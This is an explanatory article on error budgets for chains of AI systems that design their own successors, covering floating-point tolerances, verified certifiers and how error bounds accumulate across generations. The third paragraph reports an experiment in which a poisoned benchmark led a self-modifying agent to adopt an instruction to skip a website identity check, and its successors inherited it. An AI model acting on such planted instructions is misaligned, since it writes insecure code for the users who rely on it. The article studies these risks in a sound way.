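# Error budgets across generations of self-designed AI successors

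## Specifications, rounding, and two ways to check a successor

An AI system that designs its own successor can, in principle, prove something about that successor before it takes over. For software that computes with physical quantities, the proof will often show only that the new system's outputs stay within a small numerical tolerance of the old system's. If the new system then designs a third, and the third a fourth, each proof covers two consecutive systems, but none compares the latest system with the mathematical description from which the first one started. An error budget sets how far the outputs may depart from that original description before something important can fail, and divides this allowance among the generations and among the sources of error within each.

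The worry that errors accumulate across generations of self-improving programs predates present systems. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) compares the process to the accumulation of mutations in living things. A bug that does no visible harm is hard to detect, so it passes to the next generation, where further bugs build on it. Eventually there are enough of them to make the system malfunction or misjudge the quality of its own successors. Yampolskiy was concerned with undetected programming mistakes, whereas a tolerance is an error that somebody has proved a limit on and decided to accept, but it is inherited in the same way.

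Some experimental evidence supports the inheritance, though not the build-up. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno poisoned the benchmark that a self-modifying agent used to improve itself. They added tasks in which a standard check on a website's identity gets in the way. The agent adopted a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

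No AI system yet designs its successor alone, though AI now does much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, but that AI was not yet designing its successors fully autonomously. By August Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, where "leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which took those figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, added that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the areas measured. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, according to the September instalment of the company's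 *Research acceleration* (2026). The November instalment estimated that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

One of Anthropic's regular tests is close to the numerical case. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reported that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Passing these checks does not prove that the two versions agree on every input, and rewriting numerical code for speed often changes the last digits of its results.

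Nobody has built a full chain of successors for a complete AI system and proved a numerical bound at every link. The parts exist separately in numerical analysis, formal verification (proving mathematically what software does), tests of AI-written numerical code, and small experiments with self-modifying controllers.

### From exact mathematics to running code

This section uses an automatic brake as its example, with invented figures. The controller computes a brake command between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking) from the car's speed v, in metres per second, and its distance d, in metres, from the point where it should stop. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, the command should be v²/(16d), capped at 1. At 20 metres per second with 60 metres to go, that is 400/960, or 0.41666… with the sixes repeating. This formula is the *specification* f, a fixed mathematical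 description, in exact real numbers, of what the system should compute.

A *finite-precision implementation* keeps a fixed number of digits for each number, so it cannot store all those sixes. *Rounding* replaces an exact result with a nearby number that the format can hold. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, which makes the command roughly 0.416666657, too small by about one part in 42 million. The *unit roundoff*, u, is the largest relative error that one rounded operation can introduce. For 32-bit floating point, u is 2^-24, about one part in 17 million, provided the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. *Overflow* occurs when the result is too large. The largest finite number in the 16-bit format is 65,504, so squaring 300 in it gives infinity instead of 90,000.

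A *tolerance* is the largest difference between two outputs that a designer will accept. With a tolerance of 0.001, a command of 0.416 passes in the situation above, but 0.415 does not. A *certificate* is a proof that a system stays within a stated tolerance of some reference on a stated set of inputs. A million successful trial runs are not a certificate, because the next input may be untested.

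The set of inputs and internal values for which the certificate holds matters as much as the tolerance. This set is called the *range precondition*, written D_n for generation n. For the brake, it might be speeds from 0 to 40 and distances from 5 to 200, which also keeps the internal value v² at or below 1,600. This range excludes a distance of 0, where the formula divides by zero and an error bound would be meaningless.

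The *margin*, M, is how far the output can depart from the specification before a required property can fail. In this example, the required property is that the car stops in time, and M is 0.010, so when f gives 0.500, any command from 0.490 to 0.510 is safe. The margin is determined by the physics of the car and the road, so better arithmetic doesn't enlarge it.

Finally, a program is a *refinement* of a more abstract description if it has been proved to do only what the description allows. If the description allows any command from 0.40 to 0.43 in some situation, a program that always returns 0.416 there refines it.

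### Why exact steps can be repeated

One program refines another if it does only what the other allows. If program B refines program A, and program C refines B, then C also refines A, and the same holds for a chain of a thousand programs.

Compilers are an example of this. A compiler translates a program from the language people write it in into instructions that a processor runs, and it is correct if the translated program behaves as the original does on every input. Suppose somebody has proved one compiler correct for every program it accepts. The compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code, and the proof covers that translation too. The newly compiled compiler therefore behaves as its source code prescribes, which makes it correct as well, and it can compile the source again. Each round guarantees the next, so by mathematical induction the guarantee holds for any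 number of rounds.

This has happened in practice, though rarely. CakeML, a verified compiler for a language of the ML family, compiles itself. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant. A 2026 proposal would use the idea as a test bed for safe self-improvement. The task is to build a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself, uses large amounts of parallel computing to search alternative programs for better ones, and carries a machine-checked proof throughout.

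Even exact preservation covers only the properties that the correctness statement mentions. Two programs can give identical answers but take different amounts of time, and on a shared compiling service that timing could reveal one customer's confidential code to another. A correct compiler can also choose among many acceptable translations, and its choice can leak a secret. The proposal's partial remedy is to define a set of acceptable deterministic behaviours and let the system pick exactly one. The induction also assumes that every generation uses the same trusted logic and proof checker. A system that has to trust its successor's own reasoning faces the Löbian obstacle, the central problem in research on "tiling agents".

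A designer may want larger improvements than are possible while keeping a program's output exactly the same. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler applied to its own source code. The first pass makes it perhaps 20% faster and the second a further 3%, and after a few more passes it stops getting faster. Larger gains require a different algorithm, which in numerical software usually produces slightly different numbers.

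### Why approximate steps are different

In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. Reordered as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the sum equals 1, whereas with real numbers the order makes no difference. A compiler that preserves behaviour exactly therefore has to keep the operations in the order the programmer wrote them, even where another order would suit parallel hardware better. A designer who wants the faster order, or a shorter number format, has to accept a weaker relation such as "equal to within 0.001".

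Being within a given tolerance is not a transitive relation. Suppose that the specification f gives 0.500, the first controller gives 0.501 and its successor gives 0.502. Each controller is within 0.001 of what it was built to match, but the successor is 0.002 away from f. In the language of refinement, the successor satisfies the description "anything within 0.001 of the first controller", but that description allows commands that "anything within 0.001 of f" rules out.

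Two such proofs do support a bound equal to the sum of their tolerances. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. The true error may well be smaller, since errors can cancel, and the successor might have come out at exactly 0.500. But the proofs limit only the size of each difference, not its direction, so a guarantee has to allow for the errors adding up. Over many generations, the total also depends on the *amplification factor*, L, by which building the next generation multiplies an error already present (with L = 2, an inherited error of 0.001 becomes 0.002). Depending on L, the bound can grow steadily, grow explosively or level off.

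### Two references for one successor

Write S_0 for the first system in the chain as it runs on real hardware, and S_n for generation n. There are two things against which to check S_n. One is its predecessor:

|S_n(x) − S_{n−1}(x)| ≤ d_n for every x in D_n.

The number d_n is the *link tolerance*, the largest proved difference between the two generations. The other reference is the original specification:

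|S_n(x) − f(x)| ≤ e_n for every x in D_n.

Here e_n is the *deviation*, the proved bound on the difference between generation n and f. A designer can get this bound directly, with a proof about S_n and f, or by adding up the errors allowed at each link. *Re-anchoring* means doing the direct proof for a later generation, so that a new bound replaces the accumulated one.

The margin is a distance from f, so the second inequality bears on safety. A designer might still choose the first, mainly because it may take less work to prove. Yampolskiy points out that a proof about a program applies only to that particular source code, so every rewrite needs a new proof. He suspected that re-proving slightly modified code would be easier than proving completely new code. The reasoning is sound enough for small changes. If S_n differs from S_{n−1} in one routine out of a thousand, the proof only has to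 bound the effect of that routine, because the other 999 are unchanged. A direct proof against f has to account for every approximation in the program, including those that earlier generations introduced and earlier proofs already covered. It also requires returning to the original specification and reasoning about exact real numbers, while a comparison of two programs can often stay within the arithmetic they both use.

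Checking each successor against its predecessor gives this saving, but the reference then changes every generation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the papers concern the first kind. Checking every generation against f also belongs there, with a formal proof where most of those papers use a test suite or a learned judge. A chain of predecessor checks is harder to classify, because the criterion is still "within 0.001" but each generation is compared with a different system.

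The proof that takes less work may also become unavailable. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to the mechanism of improvement can invalidate earlier verification results. If S_4 uses a different method to build S_5 than S_3 used to build S_4, a theorem about the earlier step may not apply to the later one, and d_5 then requires a new argument.

For the brake, the chain starts with a certificate that S_0 stays within e_0 = 0.001 of f. This bound covers rounding and any shortcuts in the program, such as reading commands from a stored table instead of dividing. S_0 designs a faster controller, S_1, which designs S_2, and so on. Each new controller comes with a proof that it stays within 0.001 of its predecessor, so the link tolerance is 0.001 at every step, but nobody checks the later controllers directly against f. The margin stays at 0.010 throughout. The engineers need to know for how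 many generations these proofs still guarantee that the car stops in time.

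## Certifying the first system against the specification

Every later total in the brake's chain starts from e_0, so the first task is to prove that bound for every input in D_0.

Suppose the brake program squares v, multiplies d by 16, divides the first result by the second and caps the answer at 1, and that the format holds v and d exactly. Multiplying by 16 and applying the cap are exact in binary. The squaring and the division each introduce a relative error of at most u, or about 2u together. No command exceeds 1, so the absolute error is also at most about 2u, which is 0.00000012 in 32-bit floating point. That leaves nearly all of e_0 = 0.001 for shortcuts. In the 16-bit format, where u is 2^-11, the same two roundings could use up 0.00098 and leave almost nothing.

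Even a small neural network performs hundreds of thousands of such operations, and the errors of each layer feed into the next. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives a method for bounding these errors. Here f is the network's formula, with its trained weights, evaluated in exact real numbers. The bound does not cover whether that formula recognises images correctly.

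### The check in real arithmetic

Murray's networks are classifiers. Each network scores every class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The answer for an input x is *robust* at radius ε if every input within straight-line distance ε of x gets the same answer.

The check uses the winning class's lead over each rival, meaning the difference between their two scores. (Murray calls this the margin, but it is not the margin M of an error budget.) A *Lipschitz constant* K for the lead limits how fast it can change: if two inputs are a distance t apart, their leads differ by at most K × t. Moving from x to another input within ε can therefore reduce the lead by at most K × ε, and the answer is robust if, for every rival class,

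lead(x) > K × ε.

For example, if the lead is 0.9, K is 2 and ε is 0.3 (invented figures), the lead can shrink by at most 0.6, so the rival can't overtake.

K can be computed from the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and each hidden layer then replaces negative numbers with zero. Replacing negatives never moves two vectors further apart, and a matrix increases the distance between them by at most a factor called its *spectral norm*. A valid K is therefore the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. This usually overstates the network's sensitivity, since the worst case seldom occurs in every layer at once.

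Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, had already written a program for this check and proved its code correct. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it does no rounding. But the proof assumes the network also runs in exact real arithmetic, which deployed networks do not.

### False certificates

K might have been overstated by enough to offset the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this by searching for false certificates, where the check certifies an input but the running network assigns a different class to another input within the radius. The search started from a test image, crossed the boundary between two classes and then moved closer to that boundary. Murray used three image classifiers, for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and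 collected 30 false certificates for each model in each number format.

| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32-bit | about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| 64-bit | about 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |

The radii at 32 and 64 bits are far too small to matter in practice. A further search, using 32-bit arithmetic and ordinary 8-bit images, tested the radii at which researchers normally evaluate these models (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). It found no false certificates for any test image, because the rounding errors were tiny and most images had passed the check by a wide margin. So the real-arithmetic certificates were good enough for these models, but the check doesn't establish that the rounding errors are small. If someone chooses a network's weights deliberately, false certificates can appear for ordinary images at the standard radii too.

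A larger K would not fix the check. A program that rounds to three decimal places turns 0.4164999 into 0.416 and 0.4165001 into 0.417, so the outputs differ by 5,000 times as much as the inputs. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.4165 from opposite sides. Floating-point execution jumps in the same way, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. Murray therefore keeps the K of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores at every input within the radius.

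### Bounding the error layer by layer

The starting point is the *standard model* of floating-point error, which treats each rounded operation as

computed result = exact result × (1 + δ) + η, with |δ| ≤ u.

The term η covers results so close to zero that the format runs short of digits. At 32 bits it is at most 2^-150. A layer mostly computes dot products, which multiply n pairs of numbers and add the results. The relative errors in a dot product compound to at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. When n × u is small, this factor is close to n × u. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the factor for the first layer is about 0.005% at 32 bits but 47% at 16 bits.

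The standard model holds only if nothing overflows, and Murray has to rule overflow out for every input within ε of x. This requires two numbers for each layer k:

- r_k limits the length of the vector that the exact network produces at that layer.
- g_k limits how far rounding has moved the vector by then.

At the input, r_0 is the length of x plus ε, and g_0 is zero because the network uses the stored input exactly. Each later r_k is the layer's spectral norm times r_{k−1}, plus the length of the layer's bias vector (the constants it adds to its dot products).

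The vector that the running program passes into layer k then has a length of at most r_{k−1} + g_{k−1}. This bound times the length of the longest row of weights is an upper limit on the sum of absolute products in any of the layer's dot products. If that limit plus the largest bias and an allowance for rounding is below the largest finite number in the format, no sum in the layer can overflow. A similar comparison covers the largest single product. For the brake, neither v² nor 16d exceeds 3,200, which is far below even the 16-bit format's limit.

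Once a layer has passed, its rounding error obeys

g_k = a_k × g_{k−1} + b_k.

The factor a_k is slightly more than the spectral norm, and it multiplies the error from the previous layer. The term b_k is the layer's own new error, which grows with u, with the number of inputs to the layer and with r_{k−1}, the size of the numbers it rounds. With a_k = 2 and b_k = 0.00001 at every layer, the bound is 0.00001 after the first layer, 0.00003 after the second and 0.00007 after the third. The overflow checks and error bounds alternate, starting from g_0 = 0, so the argument isn't circular. For example, checking layer 5 requires g_4, and g_5 is valid only if layer 5 passes.

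In the last layer, the bound applies to the error in the lead. The program rounds the two scores separately, so their errors may not cancel, and the bound has to add their sizes. The result, E, is the largest amount by which rounding can change the lead, and it serves as e_0 for this output.

### The strengthened check

Murray needs the running network's lead to stay positive at every nearby input x'. The argument has three steps:

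1. At x', the running network's lead is at least the exact network's lead minus E_near, the error bound for all inputs within ε.
2. The exact network's lead at x' is at least its lead at x minus K × ε.
3. The exact network's lead at x is at least the running network's lead there minus E_x, the error bound at x alone.

Putting these together, the answer is robust in floating point if

running lead(x) > K × ε + E_x + E_near.

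The error counts twice because the Lipschitz constant applies to the exact network, so the check has to allow for the difference between the running network and the exact one at both x' and x. Suppose E_x is 0.10 and E_near is 0.12 in the earlier example. A lead of 0.9 still passes because it exceeds 0.6 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.82. A lead of 0.8, which passed the old check, now fails. Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found.

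These worst-case bounds are often much larger than the actual errors, and before deployment there is time to tighten them. Murray runs the network again at x, with the same weights but in 64-bit arithmetic, and measures the distance between the two runs at the last hidden layer. The 64-bit run has its own tiny, proved error bound. By the triangle inequality, the 32-bit run's distance from the exact network is at most the measured distance plus that bound, which usually gives a much smaller E_x.

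A measurement at x doesn't cover nearby inputs, so E_near must be handled differently. Murray measures the lengths of the vectors in the 64-bit run, adds the most that a change of ε in the input could contribute, and uses the results in place of r_k. These are usually smaller than r_k, and rounding error is proportional to length, so the bound shrinks. The certificate is still a proof because it allows for the error in each measured number.

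### Rounding inside the certifier

The certifier is also a numerical program, and an error that makes K too small can produce a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues found that rounding made an earlier, unverified certifier compute Lipschitz constants of 0 for models with very small weights. That certifier also estimated spectral norms by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so its estimates can be too small even without rounding error.

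*Gram iteration* approaches a matrix's spectral norm from above. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its spectral norm. After several rounds, the certifier takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's spectral norm. It then takes one more square root per round, which undoes the squarings and shrinks the overestimate. After 12 rounds, an overestimate by a factor of 16 shrinks to less than 0.1%.

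Tobler and colleagues computed the norms with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 model. Murray does the multiplications in 64-bit floating point, bounds the rounding error of each round and adds that bound to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole model, and the norms agree with the exact-fraction ones to within 3.5 parts in 100 billion.

Murray checked the theory, including this procedure, in the Rocq proof assistant. The certifier that produced the experimental results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, and nobody has proved it correct. On the three image models, its real-arithmetic part gives exactly the same output as the verified certifier, but a bug in the floating-point part could still yield a bound that is too small. Any chain that started from such a bound would contain the same mistake.

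### What the rounding allowance costs

Murray reports *verified robust accuracy*, the share of test points that the network classifies correctly and the certifier certifies. The first column below ignores rounding in the network. The other percentages are for 32-bit execution, first with worst-case bounds and then with the 64-bit measurements. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

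| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bounds | With measurements | Points lost (worst-case / measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 0.23 / 0.09 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 1.07 / 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 18.99 / 8.43 |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 3.56 / 0.72 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 0.83 / 0.36 |
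| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 2.92 / 1.19 |

The CIFAR-10 result is due to the inputs rather than the size of the network, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the allowance K × ε grows with the perturbation. The input is about 207 times as long as the perturbation for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times as long for 62-class EMNIST. Widening the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 units also raised the loss in certified points from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points under worst-case bounds, though measurement recovered most of it.

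The choice of number format matters more than any of this. At 64 bits, allowing for rounding error did not reduce what the method could certify on any model, but at 16 bits the method certified nothing.

A valid bound can also be too loose to use. Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich that tracks upper and lower limits for every neuron and can also allow for rounding. As released, ERAN's 32-bit analysis verified 90.46% of the MNIST test points but at most 0.02% on each of the other four image models. Murray then built a more favourable version, which analyses the network in 64-bit arithmetic and allows for only part of the 32-bit rounding. It also had an easier task, because it had to cover only a subset of the perturbations that Murray's method covers.

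| Dataset | ERAN, rounding ignored | ERAN, 32-bit | Share ERAN keeps | Share Murray's method keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 35.4% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 7.3% | 76.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 70.0% | 99.5% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 1.3% | 98.3% |

ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the width and depth of the network. Murray's method adds one allowance to the lead, and that allowance compounds only through the spectral norms. Murray's method was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. In an error budget, an unnecessarily large e_0 leaves less margin for later generations.

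The method covers only networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding of their own, which excludes the common sigmoid and tanh functions. Murray leaves fused operations and specialised hardware to future work.

### Bounding the answer from one side

A program can also bound the exact value without estimating the error in advance. It computes two numbers, one that is never above the exact value and one that is never below it. Processors support this through *directed rounding*, which rounds every result down, or every result up, instead of to the nearest number in the format. In three-decimal arithmetic, 400/960 becomes 0.416 rounded down and 0.417 rounded up.

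*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Isabelle proof assistant to carry verification from the mathematics through to low-level code. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a system that moves between states, partly by choice and partly by chance. A typical question is how likely a router's queue is to overflow if every choice goes the worst way. The usual method repeatedly improves an estimate until it barely changes, but the estimate can still be far from the true probability.

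*Interval iteration* keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the probability of reaching the target from each state. The lower estimate starts at 1 for the target state and 0 for all others. The upper estimate starts at 0 for states that cannot reach the target and 1 for all others. Each round replaces each estimate with a weighted average of the corresponding estimates for the possible next states, taking the best or worst available choice. The lower estimates rise and the upper ones fall, and the true probability always lies between them.

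The floating-point version rounds every lower estimate down and every upper estimate up. Kohlen and colleagues had to add some conditions to make this work:

- All values must be non-negative. The number −2 is a lower bound for 1, but −2 × −2 is 4, which is not a lower bound for 1 × 1.
- No operation may produce "not a number", the special value that results from multiplying zero by infinity, because it is neither above nor below anything. The proof therefore requires the transition probabilities to be positive and finite.
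- Comparing two lower bounds reveals nothing about which exact value is larger. If an upper bound for one value is below a lower bound for another, the first value really is smaller.

Under these conditions, the bounds remain valid after any number of steps. The averaging operation is *monotone*, meaning that larger inputs never give a smaller result. Applied to lower bounds, it gives a lower bound, and rounding down can only lower it further. The relation "no greater than" is also transitive, unlike "within 0.001 of". Kohlen and colleagues could therefore prove each stage separately, from the real-number algorithm to the final code, and combine the proofs into one theorem. Similarly, in a chain of successors, if each generation's lower output is never above its predecessor's, the thousandth generation's is still a lower bound for f. If an operation isn't increasing in every input, the program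 has to choose the bounds accordingly. For example, the brake's division needs the upper bound for d to give a lower bound for v²/(16d).

The interval can still widen at every step. Multiplying 0.416 and 0.417 by 1.7 and rounding outwards gives 0.707 and 0.709, so the exact value, 0.70833…, is still inside, but the gap has doubled. Directed rounding also allows an error of up to 2u per operation instead of u. The final theorem guarantees that the two outputs enclose the true probability, but it doesn't limit the gap between them. A program that stopped at once and returned its starting values would also satisfy the theorem. The proof that the two estimates converge applies only to exact real arithmetic.

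On each of 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states, the verified program brought the two estimates to within one millionth of each other, about as quickly as the unverified programs it was meant to replace. Some of the surrounding software remains unverified, including the code that simplifies the model beforehand and the code that converts its probabilities to floating point.

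This method bounds the error only after a run, using the gap between the two outputs. The brake needs an e_0 that holds in advance for all of D_0. Its designers would have to either prove a bound on the gap with an analysis like Murray's, or have the controller reject any command whose bounds are more than 0.001 apart and fall back on something else.

### What a certificate has to specify

Anyone who relies on e_0 later, including the designer of a successor, needs to know exactly what it covers. For the brake, with the direct calculation at 32 bits, a usable certificate would contain the following:

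| Item | Entry for S_0 |
|---|---|
| Reference | v²/(16d), capped at 1, in exact real numbers |
| Tolerance | 0.001 |
| Norm | absolute difference between two commands |
| Input set | v from 0 to 40 and d from 5 to 200, both exactly representable at 32 bits |
| Number format | 32-bit floating point, rounding to nearest, no overflow |
| Order of operations | v × v; 16 × d; divide; cap |

A proof about a network must make clear which version it covers, because one network can exist in several. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often export a trained network to another file format before verifying it. The conversion can change the network's behaviour, for example in how it pads the edges of an image. The proof is then about a different network from the one in use. The paper's software, written in the Lean proof assistant, keeps a single definition of the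 network and interprets it in real numbers, 32-bit floating point or intervals, so that it is clear which of these a proof concerns.

The norm measures the difference between two outputs. The choice of norm hardly matters for a single brake command. But for a system with 100 outputs, a tolerance of 0.001 on each one permits a straight-line distance of up to 0.01 between the two output vectors, so a successor's designer who confused the two measures would be wrong by a factor of ten.

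The number format should include the rounding rule and the treatment of very large and very small results. An error theorem applies to a particular run only if the run satisfies the theorem's assumptions, as Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues note in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026). Their Lean library, VSCL, proves bounds for many standard algorithms assuming that no operation overflows or underflows, and connecting those bounds to the arithmetic of real formats is still future work. Other libraries fill part of this gap. LAProof, on which Murray built, allows for underflow, and another Lean library for floating-point arithmetic, published in 2026, can certify ranges and error bounds for some sums and dot products over a whole set of inputs.

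Where a proof for the whole input set is infeasible, Fountoulakis and colleagues suggest certifying the particular answer. The brake command c should satisfy 16dc = v², so a checker can compute 16dc and compare it with v². For c = 0.416, v = 20 and d = 60, 16dc is 399.36, which is 0.64 short of v² = 400. Dividing by 16d = 960 gives an error in c of 0.00067, within the tolerance. This check requires no proof about the program that produced c, but the checker has to allow for its own rounding. The result holds only for that one command, so the controller would have to repeat the check every time it brakes.

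The order of operations is the easiest item to leave out, because it makes no difference in exact arithmetic. It can change the result when numbers are rounded, so Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof about the full-precision network does not cover the deployed one. Suppose the brake runs in 16-bit arithmetic and a compiler replaces the division by 16d with a multiplication by its reciprocal, which is often faster. The calculation now has three roundings instead of two, so the proved error bound rises from 0.00098 to 0.00147 and the certificate for e_0 = 0.001 no longer applies.

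## Adding up the errors: linear, geometric or bounded growth

In the brake's chain, e_0 and every link tolerance are 0.001. For any input x that both the certificate for S_0 and the proof about S_1 cover, the triangle inequality gives

|S_1(x) − f(x)| ≤ |S_1(x) − S_0(x)| + |S_0(x) − f(x)| ≤ d_1 + e_0.

So e_1 is 0.002. The same argument leads from e_1 to e_2, and after n repetitions

e_n = e_0 + d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n,

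provided that x lies in the input range of every proof in the chain. If every link tolerance equals d, the bound is e_0 + n × d, which grows linearly. For the brake it is 0.001 × (n + 1). It reaches the margin of 0.010 at the ninth successor and exceeds it at the tenth. The tenth successor may well stop the car in time, but the proofs no longer guarantee it.

No smaller bound follows from these proofs alone. If S_0 brakes 0.001 harder than f and each successor brakes 0.001 harder than its predecessor, every proof is correct, but S_9 gives 0.510 where f gives 0.500, a difference at the edge of the margin.

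Growth stays linear only if the tolerances don't rise. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, examined the test histories of 11 open-source libraries of GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and found that developers had loosened numerical tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. Those tolerances apply to tests rather than proofs, but the same habit would reduce the number of successors that stay within the margin. If the brake's engineers allowed 0.001 for S_1, 0.0011 for S_2 and so on, the bound would exceed the margin at the seventh successor instead of the tenth.

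### Distances between systems that act over time

A controller produces a whole sequence of commands in one run, and some systems produce actions rather than numbers. *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) develops a general way to measure how far such systems are from their specifications. One example is a level crossing where the gates have to close 60 seconds before the train arrives. One model guarantees 60 seconds, another guarantees 58, and a third guarantees only one. Ordinary verification rejects both the second and third models, although 58 seconds might be acceptable and one second is dangerous. Fahrenberg replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance, which is 0, 2 and 59 for the three models.

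*Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) proves that these *refinement distances* obey the triangle inequality, so the sum above applies to them too. It also proves that the distance is 0 whenever one system exactly refines another, so an exact step, such as recompiling with a verified compiler, uses up none of the margin. The computed distance between two specifications is an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on how far apart the resulting programs can be. The theory covers models made of states and transitions, and nobody has applied it to a chain of AI systems.

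Refinement distance depends on the direction in which it is measured. The distance from a program that always returns 0.416 to the description it refines, "anything from 0.40 to 0.43", is 0. The distance from the description to the program is 0.016, because the description also allows 0.40. Every distance in a chain has to be measured from the newer system to the older one, or we can't use the sum to prove anything about f.

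The designer also has to choose how to combine differences at separate moments. Suppose two brake controllers differ by 0.001 at each of 1,000 moments in a run. A *point-wise* distance takes the largest difference, 0.001, while an *accumulating* distance adds them all and gives 1. A discounted version multiplies the weight by a factor such as 0.9 at each successive moment, which keeps the total below 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 however long the run lasts. This discount applies only to moments within a run, so it does not make the tenth successor's link tolerance count for less than the first one's.

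If a successor replaces two components at once, their distances add up, at least under the usual way of combining quantities such as time or energy. Distances from two requirements do not always add up this way. Fahrenberg and colleagues give an example of a system at distance 1 from each of two specifications but infinitely far from their combination. For the brake, one requirement might allow only commands up to 0.415 and another only commands from 0.417. A command of 0.416 is within 0.001 of each, but no command meets both. So separate chains of proofs for each requirement do not show that the latest system is close to anything that satisfies both.

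### Tolerances that depend on the input

A single number d_n has to cover the worst input in the range. Westbrook and Chaudhuri (2013), in *A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations*, argue that for many programs the error should instead be a function of the input and of the error already present in it. In their example, a program saves time by returning x instead of sin(x), which is nearly right when x is small. Suppose the program receives x', which differs from the true x by at most err. It returns x', so for x ≥ 0

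|x' − sin(x)| ≤ |x' − x| + |x − sin(x)| ≤ err + x − sin(x).

For negative x, the last part becomes the absolute value of x − sin(x). The shortcut adds an error of 0.00017 at x = 0.1 but 0.159 at x = 1. A single tolerance for the whole range from 0 to 1 would have to be 0.159.

Error functions also combine step by step, since the output error of one operation is the input error of the next. If the program then computes a reciprocal, the error of 0.00017 at x = 0.1 becomes about 0.017, because a reciprocal multiplies small errors by about 100 there. With this method, a designer can prove a shortcut correct once and reuse the proof in other programs. Under the earlier methods that Westbrook and Chaudhuri criticise, designers had to prove the whole program again after a small change to one shortcut.

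Across a chain, error functions add separately for each input, which can save a good deal of margin. Suppose S_1 differs from S_0 by up to 0.001, but only when the car has less than 20 metres to go, and S_2 differs from S_1 by up to 0.001, but only when it has more than 100 metres to go. No input is affected by both changes, so the two links together contribute at most 0.001, whereas adding their largest tolerances would give 0.002.

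Tests of real numerical code show that rounding error can depend heavily on the input. Shi studied one step in training a neural network, the backward pass of a routine that rescales each row of numbers by its typical size. Correct versions of the routine needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on rows with values near zero, where the rescaling magnifies every rounding error. A fixed tolerance must therefore either reject some correct programs or miss some faults. Shi's tool computes a separate limit for each output, and on one GPU it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed-tolerance methods caught between 59 and 83.

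### When each generation multiplies the error

A link tolerance limits how much two finished systems can differ, so the linear sum holds however the designer built them. Other ways of accepting or building a successor can multiply the error already present.

One of these is a percentage rule. Suppose the brake's engineers accept a successor if its bound against f is at most 10% larger than its predecessor's. Then

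e_n = 1.1^n × e_0.

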